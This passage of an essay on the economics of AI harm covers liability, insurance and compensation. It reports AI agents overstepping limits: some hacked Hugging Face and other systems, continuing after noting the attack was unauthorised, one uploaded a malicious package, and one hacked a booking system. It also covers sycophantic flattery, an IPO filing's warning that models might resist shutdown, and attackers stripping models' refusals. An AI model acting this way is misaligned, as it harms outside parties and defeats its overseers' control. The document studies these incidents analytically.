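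Services Australia could not make a claim during those 84 days because it did not know it had suffered a loss. The wiki's moderators knew they were dealing with AI agents, but not whose agents they were. Roughly half the agents' accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher, but anyone can choose such a username. Fortune reports that the activity stopped abruptly after people or entities with links to OpenAI visited the wiki. This suggests the agents were OpenAI's, but a court would need more evidence.

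Delay can also increase the harm. If agents have copied a password, the owner is exposed until someone tells them to change it. Meanwhile, the internalised share λ falls because evidence disappears and the victim's staff move on to other work.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had failed to notice incidents in its own tests. It began a review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and found incidents dating back to April. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that one Claude model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python code. Another had attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and a third had attacked outside systems. Anthropic says it told everyone affected.

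It is debatable whether these cases count as misalignment. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Models are supposed to attack simulated targets in such a test. At OpenAI, some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and then continued, while others refused to take part. Even there, Jacobs reports, some security researchers blame a badly isolated test environment. The owner of a damaged website bears the same cost whatever the cause. But if the fault lay in the configuration, a better-aligned model would have done less to prevent the harm than a correct network setting, and the saving would be credited to ordinary security work.

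Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, from October 2026, adds actions outside security tests to the record. One related case is a false tip sent to a Philadelphia police site. A false tip causes no damage that someone must pay to repair. Police lose a few minutes if they recognize it as false, but detectives could spend days on it if they believe it. A person named in the tip could then come under suspicion without ever learning that the accuser was an AI system.

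### What has come back to the developers

Hugging Face has not sued, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the full records of what its agents did and to provide $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by July 27, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). About a week later, Delangue would say only that the talks were going well. He wanted developers and researchers to use the computing power to build better defences, so the $100 million is not an estimate of Hugging Face's loss, and much of the benefit would go to people the agents never affected.

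According to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian report of his interview with CNN, he also wants to stay out of court because Hugging Face, with about 200 staff, has neither the resources nor the wish for long litigation against the largest AI developers. If a well-known technology company finds a lawsuit too expensive even when the culprit has confessed, the moderators of a wiki are unlikely to sue.

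A lawsuit over the hack asks a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI says the suit has no merit. A court order could prevent future harm, but it would not compensate anyone for the harm done in July. Fifteen attorneys general have also told OpenAI to preserve its evidence, according to *The Great Misalignment* (Gravestein, 2026). This keeps later claims possible but does not itself compensate anyone. Hugging Face reported the breach to law enforcement. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had disclosed the matter to federal authorities.

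Criminal law is hard to apply to these cases. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot hold intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that a person or company had the intent or knowledge, which is very difficult when the agent did something its operator neither ordered nor foresaw. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, wants Australia to prosecute anyway and calls OpenAI's security woeful.

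Australia's prime minister at first promised legal consequences for the Medicare breach. The federal police later confirmed that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and OpenAI will probably face no penalty, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government plans a regulator that can impose large penalties and is considering a new offence of failing to prevent such behaviour. These measures would raise λ for the next incident. OpenAI apologised and offered to help strengthen the country's cyber defences in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The offer is a kind of compensation, but OpenAI did not state its value.

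No published figure shows OpenAI paying damages or a fine for these incidents. Its λ is still above zero because lost business also counts. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini expects its handling of the affair to affect the share price.

The review is a large private cost to OpenAI, but it does not compensate outsiders. Hugging Face gains nothing from the millions of dollars OpenAI has spent reading its own records, beyond whatever it learns about what happened. The expense can still change OpenAI's behaviour, because a developer that expects to spend $45 million after an incident has a reason to spend something on preventing one, even if no victim ever sues.

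That reason is weaker for a developer that doesn't look for harm. OpenAI is paying to discover harm that many of the victims had not noticed, and each discovery can bring it an angry government or a new claim. A less scrupulous company could skip the search to save money and avoid embarrassment. The Australian plan tries to address this by requiring reports within a fixed time and giving companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. Its success will depend on how often hidden breaches come out anyway. If a search costs $45 million and outsiders would uncover the breach one time in five, a company that cares only about money will search only if the penalty for an unreported breach exceeds $225 million.

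## Harm from AI that does what its operator wants

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. But people also use AI systems to harm others on purpose, or to make money in ways that harm them. In those cases, a system that serves its operator better can do more damage.

Suppose a rival of the online grocer from the earlier example rents an AI agent and tells it to knock the grocer's website offline. A crash would again cost the grocer $60,000. If the agent often misunderstands instructions and succeeds half the time, the external harm H is $30,000. If a better-aligned agent succeeds nine times in ten, H rises to $54,000. The rival also spends less on checking the better-aligned agent's work, so its own costs fall, but social cost rises unless that saving exceeds $24,000.

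### Direct and social alignment

The distinction between direct alignment, with the operator's goals, and social alignment, with those of society, comes from Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*

The same harm can be a failure of direct or social alignment, depending on what the operator wants. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation model to increase engagement on a social network, and it also increases political polarisation. If Mark is dismayed, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the model too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the model is doing what he wants and social alignment has failed. Better engineering can help in the first case, but in the second Mark needs a reason to care about the polarisation.

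Korinek and Balwit take their ideal of social alignment from welfare economics, which compares how good different outcomes are for society. They assume that society can rank all the choices facing the AI system, and that society builds and controls the system. Society would then be the operator, so direct alignment would be enough. A perfectly altruistic operator would do equally well, although Korinek and Balwit warn that an altruist who misjudges what society wants becomes a dictator.

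A social welfare function represents society's ranking of outcomes as scores. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's welfare, while a Rawlsian one counts only the welfare of the worst-off person. If one policy gives two people 10 and 2 units of welfare and another gives them 5 each, the utilitarian function ranks the first policy higher (12 against 10) and the Rawlsian function ranks the second higher (5 against 2). The sum C + D + H resembles a simple utilitarian function because a dollar of loss counts equally whoever bears it, which is convenient but still a moral choice.

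Korinek and Balwit think nobody can fully reach the ideal, because members of society disagree and there is no general way to combine their rankings into one. Suppose three people vote on whether a streaming service should accept AI-generated songs freely, label them or ban them.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Accept | Label | Ban |
| Ben | Label | Ban | Accept |
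| Chloe | Ban | Accept | Label |

(Chloe thinks labels would make the songs respectable.) Two of the three prefer accepting to labelling, two prefer labelling to banning, and two prefer banning to accepting. Whatever the service does, a majority would prefer something else. Condorcet described this problem in 1785. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, under some modest conditions, every method of combining people's rankings can fail to give a consistent result unless one person decides everything.

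Korinek and Balwit settle for a partial ordering, in which people may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. They call a system socially aligned if it never contradicts the rankings that society generally agrees on. Larger groups agree on less, but almost everyone wants to avoid human extinction.

This standard is enough to condemn the attack on the grocer. It is much less useful for judging Mark's social network, because people disagree about how bad polarisation is and what they would give up to reduce it. Any dollar figure for that part of H therefore includes a political judgement. Social alignment also allows H to be above zero if society would accept the harm for the sake of the benefits.

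### The interests of four parties

Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, and note that these could be different parties. When they are, the developer may gain at the user's expense. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats alignment as a relationship among the AI agent, its user, its developer and society, and lists eight ways alignment can fail.

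| Who gains unduly | Who loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | User | The agent manipulates the user to serve its own goals |
| AI agent | Society | The manipulation spreads misinformation |
| User | Society | The user dominates other people or passes costs on to them |
| Developer | User | The developer's system manipulates the user for the developer's benefit |
| Developer | Society | The developer profits from a product that creates undue risk |
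| Society | User | The system restricts the user too much for the sake of national security |
| Nobody | User | The system breaks and harms the user |
| Nobody | Society | The system is unfair in a way that helps no one |

A deployer has a selfish reason to pay for a system that doesn't break down or manipulate it, but not for one that stops the deployer from passing costs on to other people. Most of the savings from alignment come from fixing failures that hurt the deployer, so they are little evidence about failures that benefit it.

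An assistant may favour its user to some extent. If it books the last table at a restaurant, somebody else goes without. Gabriel and colleagues object only when the favour is disproportionate, and they want a fair public process to set the principles for judging when it is. They write that developers now make many of these decisions in private.

### Attackers with obedient agents

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers use software, originally designed for security testing, that directs AI agents to search a target for weaknesses. They combine it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

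The NCSC finds that these agents work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly, learn instantly from failures and cost little to run at scale. A legitimate business would want the same qualities. An attacker's agent that gave up early, or reported a break-in that hadn't happened, would waste its operator's time as a bad coding agent wastes a programmer's.

It is hard to say how much this has added to H. The attacks exploit no new kinds of weakness, and good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks the NCSC has seen. Some would have happened without AI. Boston 25 News reports an NCSC estimate that malicious cyber activity costs British organisations almost $20 billion a year, but that covers attacks of every kind. If AI raised the total by 5%, the extra harm would be about $1 billion a year. The costs also spread beyond the immediate victim. A 2025 attack on the carmaker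 Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $260 million in direct losses and hit its suppliers too.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* cites a count of 8,105 host computers running such tools. Some may belong to legitimate testers, so this is not a count of attackers.

### Royalties from songs that hardly anyone hears

Other operators don't intend harm but make money from an activity that causes it. The music streaming service Deezer now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day (Wendel 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). On peak days they make up more than half of all uploads. A year earlier, Deezer received about 50,000 a day, according to *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand for transparency* in The Straits Times.

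AI-generated tracks account for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, according to Music in Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. Up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of streams across the whole catalogue. Fraudsters typically have software play the songs repeatedly so they can collect royalties.

The money comes from other musicians. Streaming platforms pay royalties from a limited pool, so each fraudulent payment leaves less for everyone else, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Suppose a platform divides $1 million a month according to each track's share of streams. If undetected fraudulent plays make up 2% of the total, the fraudster collects $20,000. A musician who would have earned $500 gets $490 and will probably never notice. Because other musicians bear the loss, the internalised share λ is close to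 zero.

The song generator produced the songs its operator asked for, quickly and at low cost, and may have worked perfectly. The operator wants the royalties and has no interest in making musicians poorer, but musicians automatically lose money as a result. A better generator whose songs were harder to detect would make things worse for Deezer.

Most streaming fraud involves music that isn't AI-generated. Fraudulent streams make up 8% of the total. If AI tracks account for 1–3% of all streams and 85% of those are fraudulent, then fraudulent plays of AI tracks make up between 0.9% and 2.6% of the total.

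Deezer also has to pay for detection made necessary by the uploads, and the uploaders don't pay for any of it. It has kept more than 42 million AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations and tagged over 14 million albums.

### Assistants that please their users too much

A developer can also profit from behaviour that harms its own customers. Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI model to flatter people and agree with them when it shouldn't. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of its release because the model had become too sycophantic. OpenAI later said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. In a small trial before the release, users had seemed to like the new version.

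A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer at the time, and people often like bad advice. If a chatbot tells a man that he is right to stop speaking to his sister, he may rate the answer highly and keep using the chatbot, but his sister, a third party, has no chance to rate it.

OpenAI's case looks more like a mistake than a plan to profit from flattery, and public criticism gave the company a reason to fix it quickly. But milder sycophancy might attract no criticism. If customers enjoy the harmful behaviour and use the product more, the developer earns money from the harm, as though λ were negative.

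*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) cites research that found sycophancy to be widespread in assistants trained on human feedback. Another paper it cites argues that maximising engagement gives a system an incentive to change people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. Users can't inspect the training data or check whether the system is working in their interests. Lange compares developers to trustees and others who must by law put someone else's interests first. He thinks a developer has a conflict of loyalty when measures of engagement, retention or satisfaction shape training that affects users. The comparison is strongest for companions and advisers that people use for months, and weaker for a tool used once.

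When the customer is a business, some of this harm may show up in its accounts, because a firm whose assistant praises a bad plan will eventually lose money on it. An individual keeps no such accounts and may never connect a poor decision with the chatbot that encouraged it.

### Does alignment research make misuse easier?

If faithful AI systems help attackers, the research that makes them faithful might too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) develop this worry in *Misalignment or misuse?* for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that surpasses people at virtually all cognitive tasks. A misaligned AGI might take control from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal, and an aligned AGI might let the people who control it do the same. A would-be dictator needs an aligned AGI, because nobody can carry out a long plan with a system that keeps pursuing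 other goals.

If an AGI is aligned with one group, members of that group can use it against everyone else. In principle, aligning it with everyone whose interests matter morally would avoid this, because there would be nobody outside the group to ignore.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that this works in practice, because anyone with enough access to a model can use alignment techniques for other ends. Training on human ratings teaches a model whatever the raters reward. Representation engineering, which inserts patterns into a model's internal activity, can make it more honest or more deceptive. Corrigibility, which lets people correct a system, also lets someone who steals the system redirect it. In one small example of the problem, InstructGPT became more toxic than GPT-3 when researchers told it to be biased.

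The best reply is that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe only part of alignment as developers practise it. Developers usually try to make models helpful, honest and harmless, and a harmless model refuses dangerous requests even if the user means them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves note that GPT-4 resists harmful requests even from its designers. Gabriel and colleagues also insist that an assistant should defer to its user only within limits. On this view, an agent that helps with a break-in is badly aligned, however well it follows the attacker's instructions.

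This is a fair point about what "alignment" means, but an attacker can keep a model's helpfulness and remove its refusals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite studies in which a tiny amount of further training overwrote a model's safety training. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets sell models whose refusals no longer work, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are approaching the leading companies' models in hacking ability. Refusals therefore protect outsiders best when the model stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can also enforce rules and watch for abuse.

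The two parts of alignment also affect a deployer's budget differently. In the invented example of the company with ten programmers, nearly all the savings came from an agent that did its work properly, while refusals added a small cost. Customers will pay for an agent that does its work properly, but this part of alignment also helps attackers. Customers have much less reason to pay for refusals, so these depend more on a developer's conscience, its reputation and the law.

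Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative, and they don't recommend giving up on alignment. They favour work that reduces the risk of either takeover or misuse without raising the other, such as research on making a model's behaviour hold up against people trying to subvert it. They also expect measures such as independent risk assessments before release to help against both.

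### Lost income and real harm

Adding every financial loss caused by AI to H can be misleading, because a change in prices or wages usually makes somebody else better off. Suppose the grocer's rival leaves the website alone, uses AI to plan cheaper deliveries, and then cuts its prices. The grocer may lose as much money as it would if the website crashed, but shoppers get cheaper food and no food has to spoil.

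Economists call such effects pecuniary externalities. Korinek and Balwit give the example of AI systems that lower wages by replacing workers. To see how the sums differ, suppose a translator earns $50,000 a year. Her clients switch to an AI service that charges $5,000 for the same work and spends $2,000 on computing and staff.

| | She finds other work at $30,000 | She finds no other work |
|---|---|---|
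| Translator | −$20,000 | −$50,000 |
| Clients | +$45,000 | +$45,000 |
| AI service | +$3,000 | +$3,000 |
| Everyone | +$28,000 | −$2,000 |

If she finds other work, society gets the translations and whatever she now produces. If she doesn't, and her free time is worth nothing to her, society has spent $2,000 on work she was already doing. The social loss is nowhere near $50,000 in either case. Anyone who counts her full loss in H also has to count her clients' gain somewhere.

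Her loss still matters for fairness. If she is poorer than her clients, a Rawlsian welfare function would give her loss far more weight than their savings. Some of her losses are also real costs. If she becomes ill from stress or has to pay for retraining, those costs belong in H, just as an injury would. Korinek and Balwit suggest taxing excessive automation and giving the money to workers who lose their jobs, but they think banning automation would be a mistake.

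Deezer's figures mix the two kinds of loss. When a listener chooses an AI-generated song, a human musician may lose a royalty, but the listener gets a song they wanted. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that such streams bring value to users and somebody should be paid for them. Of the people who joined Deezer from other services in October, 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their library.

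Nobody enjoys the music when a bot plays it. Stolen royalties are also a transfer, since the fraudster gains what musicians lose, but most people would give a thief's gain no weight. Korinek and Balwit's partial ordering relies on this sort of broad agreement. Fraud also uses up computing power and detection work, which can't be recovered.

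## Catastrophic losses that liability and insurance do not cover

OpenAI is rich enough to pay for everything its agents damaged in the summer of 2026. A worse accident could cost more than the responsible company is worth, and then no court could make the company pay in full.

Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes an example from Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy. Someone uses an Anthropic model in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Ball puts Anthropic's worth at $800 billion, so a successful lawsuit for the full amount would bankrupt it several times over. He concludes that companies have little incentive to prevent such a disaster if prevention costs them real money today. (Ball has since announced, in *That Untravell'd World* (2026), that he was joining OpenAI.)

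A firm that can't pay the full damages it could owe is judgment-proof. The economist Steven Shavell found in 1986 that such firms tend to take too little care, because they don't pay for damage beyond their wealth.

### The most a firm can lose

Call the loss X and the firm's worth W. The firm pays X if it can afford to and W if it can't, so it pays the smaller of the two, written min(X, W). Nobody knows X in advance, so a firm deciding how careful to be has to go by expected cost, written E:

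Firm's expected payment = E[min(X, W)]

Society's expected loss = E[X]

If victims always win in court, the internalised share λ is the first figure divided by the second. It is 1 for a firm that can pay for every loss it might cause, and it falls as the losses grow beyond what the firm can pay.

Ball gives no probability, so suppose the attack he describes has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. Its expected cost is then $5 billion a year to society and $0.8 billion to the firm. A safeguard that costs $2 billion a year and halves the chance would save society $2.5 billion a year, so it is worth buying, but the firm would decline because it would save only $0.4 billion. The firm would have to be worth $4 trillion for the safeguard to pay for itself. If the attack did $50 trillion of damage, the safeguard would save society $25 billion a year and the firm still only $0.4 billion.

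Lawfare gives two real disasters for scale.

| Loss | Size | Share a firm worth $800 billion could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion | 100% |
| Ball's cyberattack | $5 trillion | 16% |
| The coronavirus pandemic, in the US alone | $16 trillion | 5% |

A cyberattack would have to be extraordinary to cause a loss as large as the one in the second row. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that even a $100 billion attack on the grid would black out around 100 million people for about a week. That is four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record, and Ball's attack would do fifty times as much damage as the $100 billion attack. A pandemic seems more likely to cause a loss too large for a company to cover, since a past pandemic has already caused one.

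Anthropic is also worth more now. It went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, including employees' stock options, and rose to around $2 trillion on the first day of trading, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. At $2 trillion, the safeguard would save the firm $1 billion a year, and the firm would still decline it.

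Victims could collect far less than Anthropic's $2 trillion valuation. A share price reflects expected future profits, most of which would disappear after the attack. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The company had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, so its suppliers would compete with the victims for its assets.

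For this reason Baker assumes that claims of $400 billion would finish off an $800 billion company. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $5 trillion loss, he puts the company's expected loss at $40 million and society's at $500 million. (Shareholders would lose the whole $800 billion, so $80 million is arguably a better figure for the company.)

Baker then asks how much the company would spend on safety if the first dollars did the most good. In his model it spends $13.3 million, while the ideal amount for society is $35.2 million. The company does more than a third of the ideal spending even though it faces only 8% of the loss. But expected damage after the company's spending is about $109 million, compared with $8.7 million after the ideal amount. (Baker gives $122 million for the first of these, which seems to include the spending itself.) The result depends on the curve he assumed for how spending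 reduces expected damage, and nobody has measured the real one.

Lawfare proposes making AI firms jointly liable, so that each has a reason to monitor the others. Five firms worth $800 billion each could in principle pay $4 trillion, which would cover most of Ball's loss but only a quarter of the pandemic's. A careful firm might reasonably object to paying for harm caused by a reckless one, especially if it had no power to stop the other firm.

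### What the law makes a developer pay

The calculation so far overstates how reliably courts would hold the developer liable, because it assumes that the developer always loses. In Ball's example, a criminal carried out the attack, and the developer would surely point this out.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the main dispute, which is whether a company should pay for any harm its agents cause, however careful it was (strict liability), or only if it failed to take reasonable precautions (negligence). A court may also have to divide the blame among several companies and the user. This is hard even in a minor case like one Axios mentions, in which an Australian asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else.

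Shavell found that negligence can work better than strict liability on a judgment-proof firm. A cheaper safeguard might cost $0.6 billion a year and again halve the chance of Ball's attack. Under strict liability, it saves the firm $0.4 billion, so the firm won't buy it. Under negligence, a firm that has bought every reasonable safeguard owes nothing, so buying this one saves the full $0.8 billion. The $2 billion safeguard is too expensive under either rule.

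Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence for other reasons. He argues that it is flexible enough for models with many uses, and that it gives more weight to the benefits a risky activity brings to outsiders. But a court has to know which precautions were reasonable, and for a technology that changes every few months, it may have only the industry's own practices as a guide.

American product liability, which holds manufacturers responsible for defective goods, mostly doesn't cover software. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball compares software contracts to the disclaimers manufacturers once attached to their products. Customers can't negotiate the terms of either. Courts stopped honouring many of the old disclaimers in the mid-twentieth century, but software companies still rely on theirs.

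The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, and applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. Victims don't have to prove that the maker was careless, and courts can ease the burden of proof when the technology is too complicated for an outsider to understand. But only individuals can claim, mainly for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data. The online grocer in the earlier example, as a business, could not claim. The EU also dropped a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue for negligence.

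Some American states now have laws specifically about catastrophic AI risk. They typically define it by a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, as the computer scientist Stephen Casper explains in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act is similar and allows fines of $3 million for repeat violations. Fines of this size would have little effect on a company's decision about a $2 billion safeguard. They apply only to breaches of the rules on safety plans and reports. They don't compensate victims of a disaster, and neither law gives victims a new right to sue.

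The laws could still help victims indirectly. A developer that publishes a safety plan and then ignores it has supplied good evidence of negligence.

Illinois has considered both more and less protection for developers. X-Risk Daily reports that OpenAI at first supported SB 3444, which critics said gave developers near-total protection from liability in return for minimal transparency. With such a shield, the firm in Ball's example would risk only lost business. OpenAI later switched its support to SB 315, which Anthropic also backed. According to The Redline Desk (2026), that bill uses the same 50-death and $1 billion thresholds and requires annual outside audits. New York's legislators had removed a similar audit requirement from the RAISE Act after the industry opposed it.

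### What insurers will cover

In the October 2026 registration statement for its share sale, Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. It writes that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models might resist being shut down, and that misbehaviour could have worse consequences as models become more autonomous. Nearly a third of the statement's 335 pages describe risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

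National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* adds that the company might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies going public list many risks, so a warning alone proves little, but conditions in the insurance market seem to support this one.

In October 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, according to Financial Times reporting in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That would cover 0.006% of Ball's loss. OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its investors' money instead, and Anthropic was already using its own funds towards a $1.5 billion legal settlement.

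Ordinary business insurance is becoming narrower too. In 2026 Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released a template that excludes damage caused by generative AI from many kinds of claim. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* reports that several big insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude such risks. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to a review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The number of filings doesn't show how many customers have policies with such an exclusion.

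Many older policies don't mention AI but may well pay for damage it causes. Lawyers call this silent cover. Insurers also sell specialist AI policies, but some pay only if a model on an agreed list was doing its declared job, so they wouldn't cover an agent that breaks into a stranger's server. Others exclude systems the customer can't explain. Bloomberg Law notes that Anthropic concedes developers can't fully control what their models do.

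Cyber insurance covers stolen data, interrupted business and some fraud, but it usually excludes bodily injury and physical damage, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, a Romanian report based on one by CNBC. If an attack shut down a hospital's computers, a policy might cover losses from the outage but not injuries to patients.

National Law Review expects AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did. Insurers first covered cyber losses under policies that didn't mention them, then excluded them, and then built a separate market. This may well happen for ordinary AI accidents, but EconoFact gives two reasons to doubt it for very large ones. Insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents, and they fear the costs could be exceedingly high. Cyber insurers could at least learn from thousands of separate breaches, whereas a flaw in one popular AI model could produce claims from all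 its users in the same week.

Better information about catastrophic AI risk would help insurers. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that they have no trusted outside assessment of this risk, and that the FRONTIER Act, a proposed American law, would encourage a profession of independent verifiers to supply one.

Even a willing insurer would have trouble finding a customer. Full cover for Ball's attack, priced to match the risk, would cost $5 billion a year, while a firm without it expects to lose $0.8 billion. The firm has little reason to pay six times as much to protect other people's money. Shavell also noticed that the firms that most need liability insurance, from the public's point of view, have the least reason to buy it.

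### Charging for a disaster before it happens

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government take on liability for AI catastrophes and charge every developer a compulsory yearly fee based on its risk. In Ball's example, the fee would be $5 billion, falling to $2.5 billion if the firm bought the $2 billion safeguard. The firm would buy it because doing so would save $0.5 billion overall. The fee works much like a tax on risk, so it encourages safeguards even against a catastrophe that would leave nobody alive to make a claim.

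Trout would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including people at the developers, who know the most but also have a reason to give low figures. To encourage honesty, he would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method in which people give their own answer and predict what others will answer. Answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted earn higher scores, which under certain assumptions makes honest answers the best strategy. The estimate would still be limited by what the experts know.

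Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants courts to make AI developers pay for the harm they cause. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he calls harms like human extinction "practically non-compensable" because nobody could sue or collect damages. Smaller disasters can also be non-compensable. In Noema's *Your AI breaks it you buy it*, he gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, for which any award would bankrupt its maker and exhaust its insurance. His essay *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* argues that most of the expected harm from AI plausibly comes from cases like these.

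Weil proposes using punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation. Courts normally award them to punish outrageous conduct. Weil would also award them after a near miss, meaning a smaller accident that the victim can sue over and that was caused by the same sort of failure that could cause a catastrophe. The firm would then pay for the possible catastrophe bit by bit, while it still had money and there were still courts.

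In a simplified example, Ball's firm could pay $0.8 trillion of the $5 trillion loss, leaving $4.2 trillion that nobody could collect. At a 0.1% annual chance of catastrophe, the expected uncollectable loss is $4.2 billion a year. Suppose the firm's models also do $100 million of ordinary damage each year, and every victim sues. If courts add $42 of punitive damages to each dollar of compensation, the firm pays the missing $4.2 billion. If the safeguard halves the risk of catastrophe, the courts would halve the punitive damages. The firm would save $2.5 billion a year, including the drop in its own expected payout for a catastrophe, so it would buy the safeguard.

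Weil would spread the charge less evenly, because his formula also considers how closely each accident is connected to the larger risk. An agent that escapes its developer's control should therefore cost its developer more than a chatbot that gives a bad recipe. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* concedes that both this connection and the expected harm from a catastrophe are hard to estimate. Weil suggests testing models for each way they could cause a catastrophe, starting with whether they have the capabilities it requires.

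In court, each side would probably hire experts, and a jury would have to decide whether the chance of something that had never happened was one in a thousand or one in a million, with billions of dollars depending on the choice. American law also restricts punitive damages. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award them, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, a ratio well below forty-two.

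The scheme could also encourage the wrong precautions. A developer might train its models to avoid the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. Weil accepts that this is a problem, which is why he wants the formula to put so much weight on the connection between the small accidents and the larger danger. Developers would also have even less reason to do what OpenAI did and search their records for incidents. If the first serious accident is the catastrophe, there will have been no earlier near miss to sue over.

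Trout argues that his fee makes better use of what developers know. It can also be charged before an accident happens. An advantage of Weil's proposal is that it gives victims a reason to sue. Hugging Face might have found a lawsuit worthwhile if it could have won many times its loss.

### Deaths that probably won't happen

Firms have another reason besides bankruptcy to neglect rare disasters. In 2016 Marc Lipsitch, Nicholas Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out that people take less care to prevent deaths that probably won't happen. A factory that kills about one worker every year and a laboratory with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people both kill one person a year on average. Each death at the factory leads to a funeral, an inspection and a bill, and its managers can work out how much a better machine would save them. The laboratory will almost certainly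 face none of these consequences in a given year, whether or not it is careful.

Lipsitch and his colleagues gave two explanations. Common ways of estimating small probabilities tend to make them too small, as when a firm judges the risk of a rare loss from ten years of records. Decision-makers also have rational incentives to treat the risk as smaller than it is. An executive will probably have left before any disaster happens, and in the meantime would get credit for the money saved on safeguards. This is true even at a firm that could pay for all the damage. Lipsitch and his colleagues saw no ethical reason to care less about the laboratory's victims.

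Stock prices reflect the risk of future disasters that investors expect to survive. Hindustan Times reports that shares in the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike more than doubled in six months, partly because of concern about AI-enabled hacking. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people who expect an AI catastrophe should make similar trades, which would test their predictions before the event.

A bet on extinction can't work, because nobody would be left to pay the winners or spend the winnings. For the same reason, a share price can't reward a company for preventing extinction. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on a safeguard that reduces the risk of everyone dying. Its shareholders are $2 billion poorer in every future where they survive. The safeguard makes those futures more likely, but it doesn't make the shares worth more in any of them, so an investor comparing the shares with cash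 will value the shares less.

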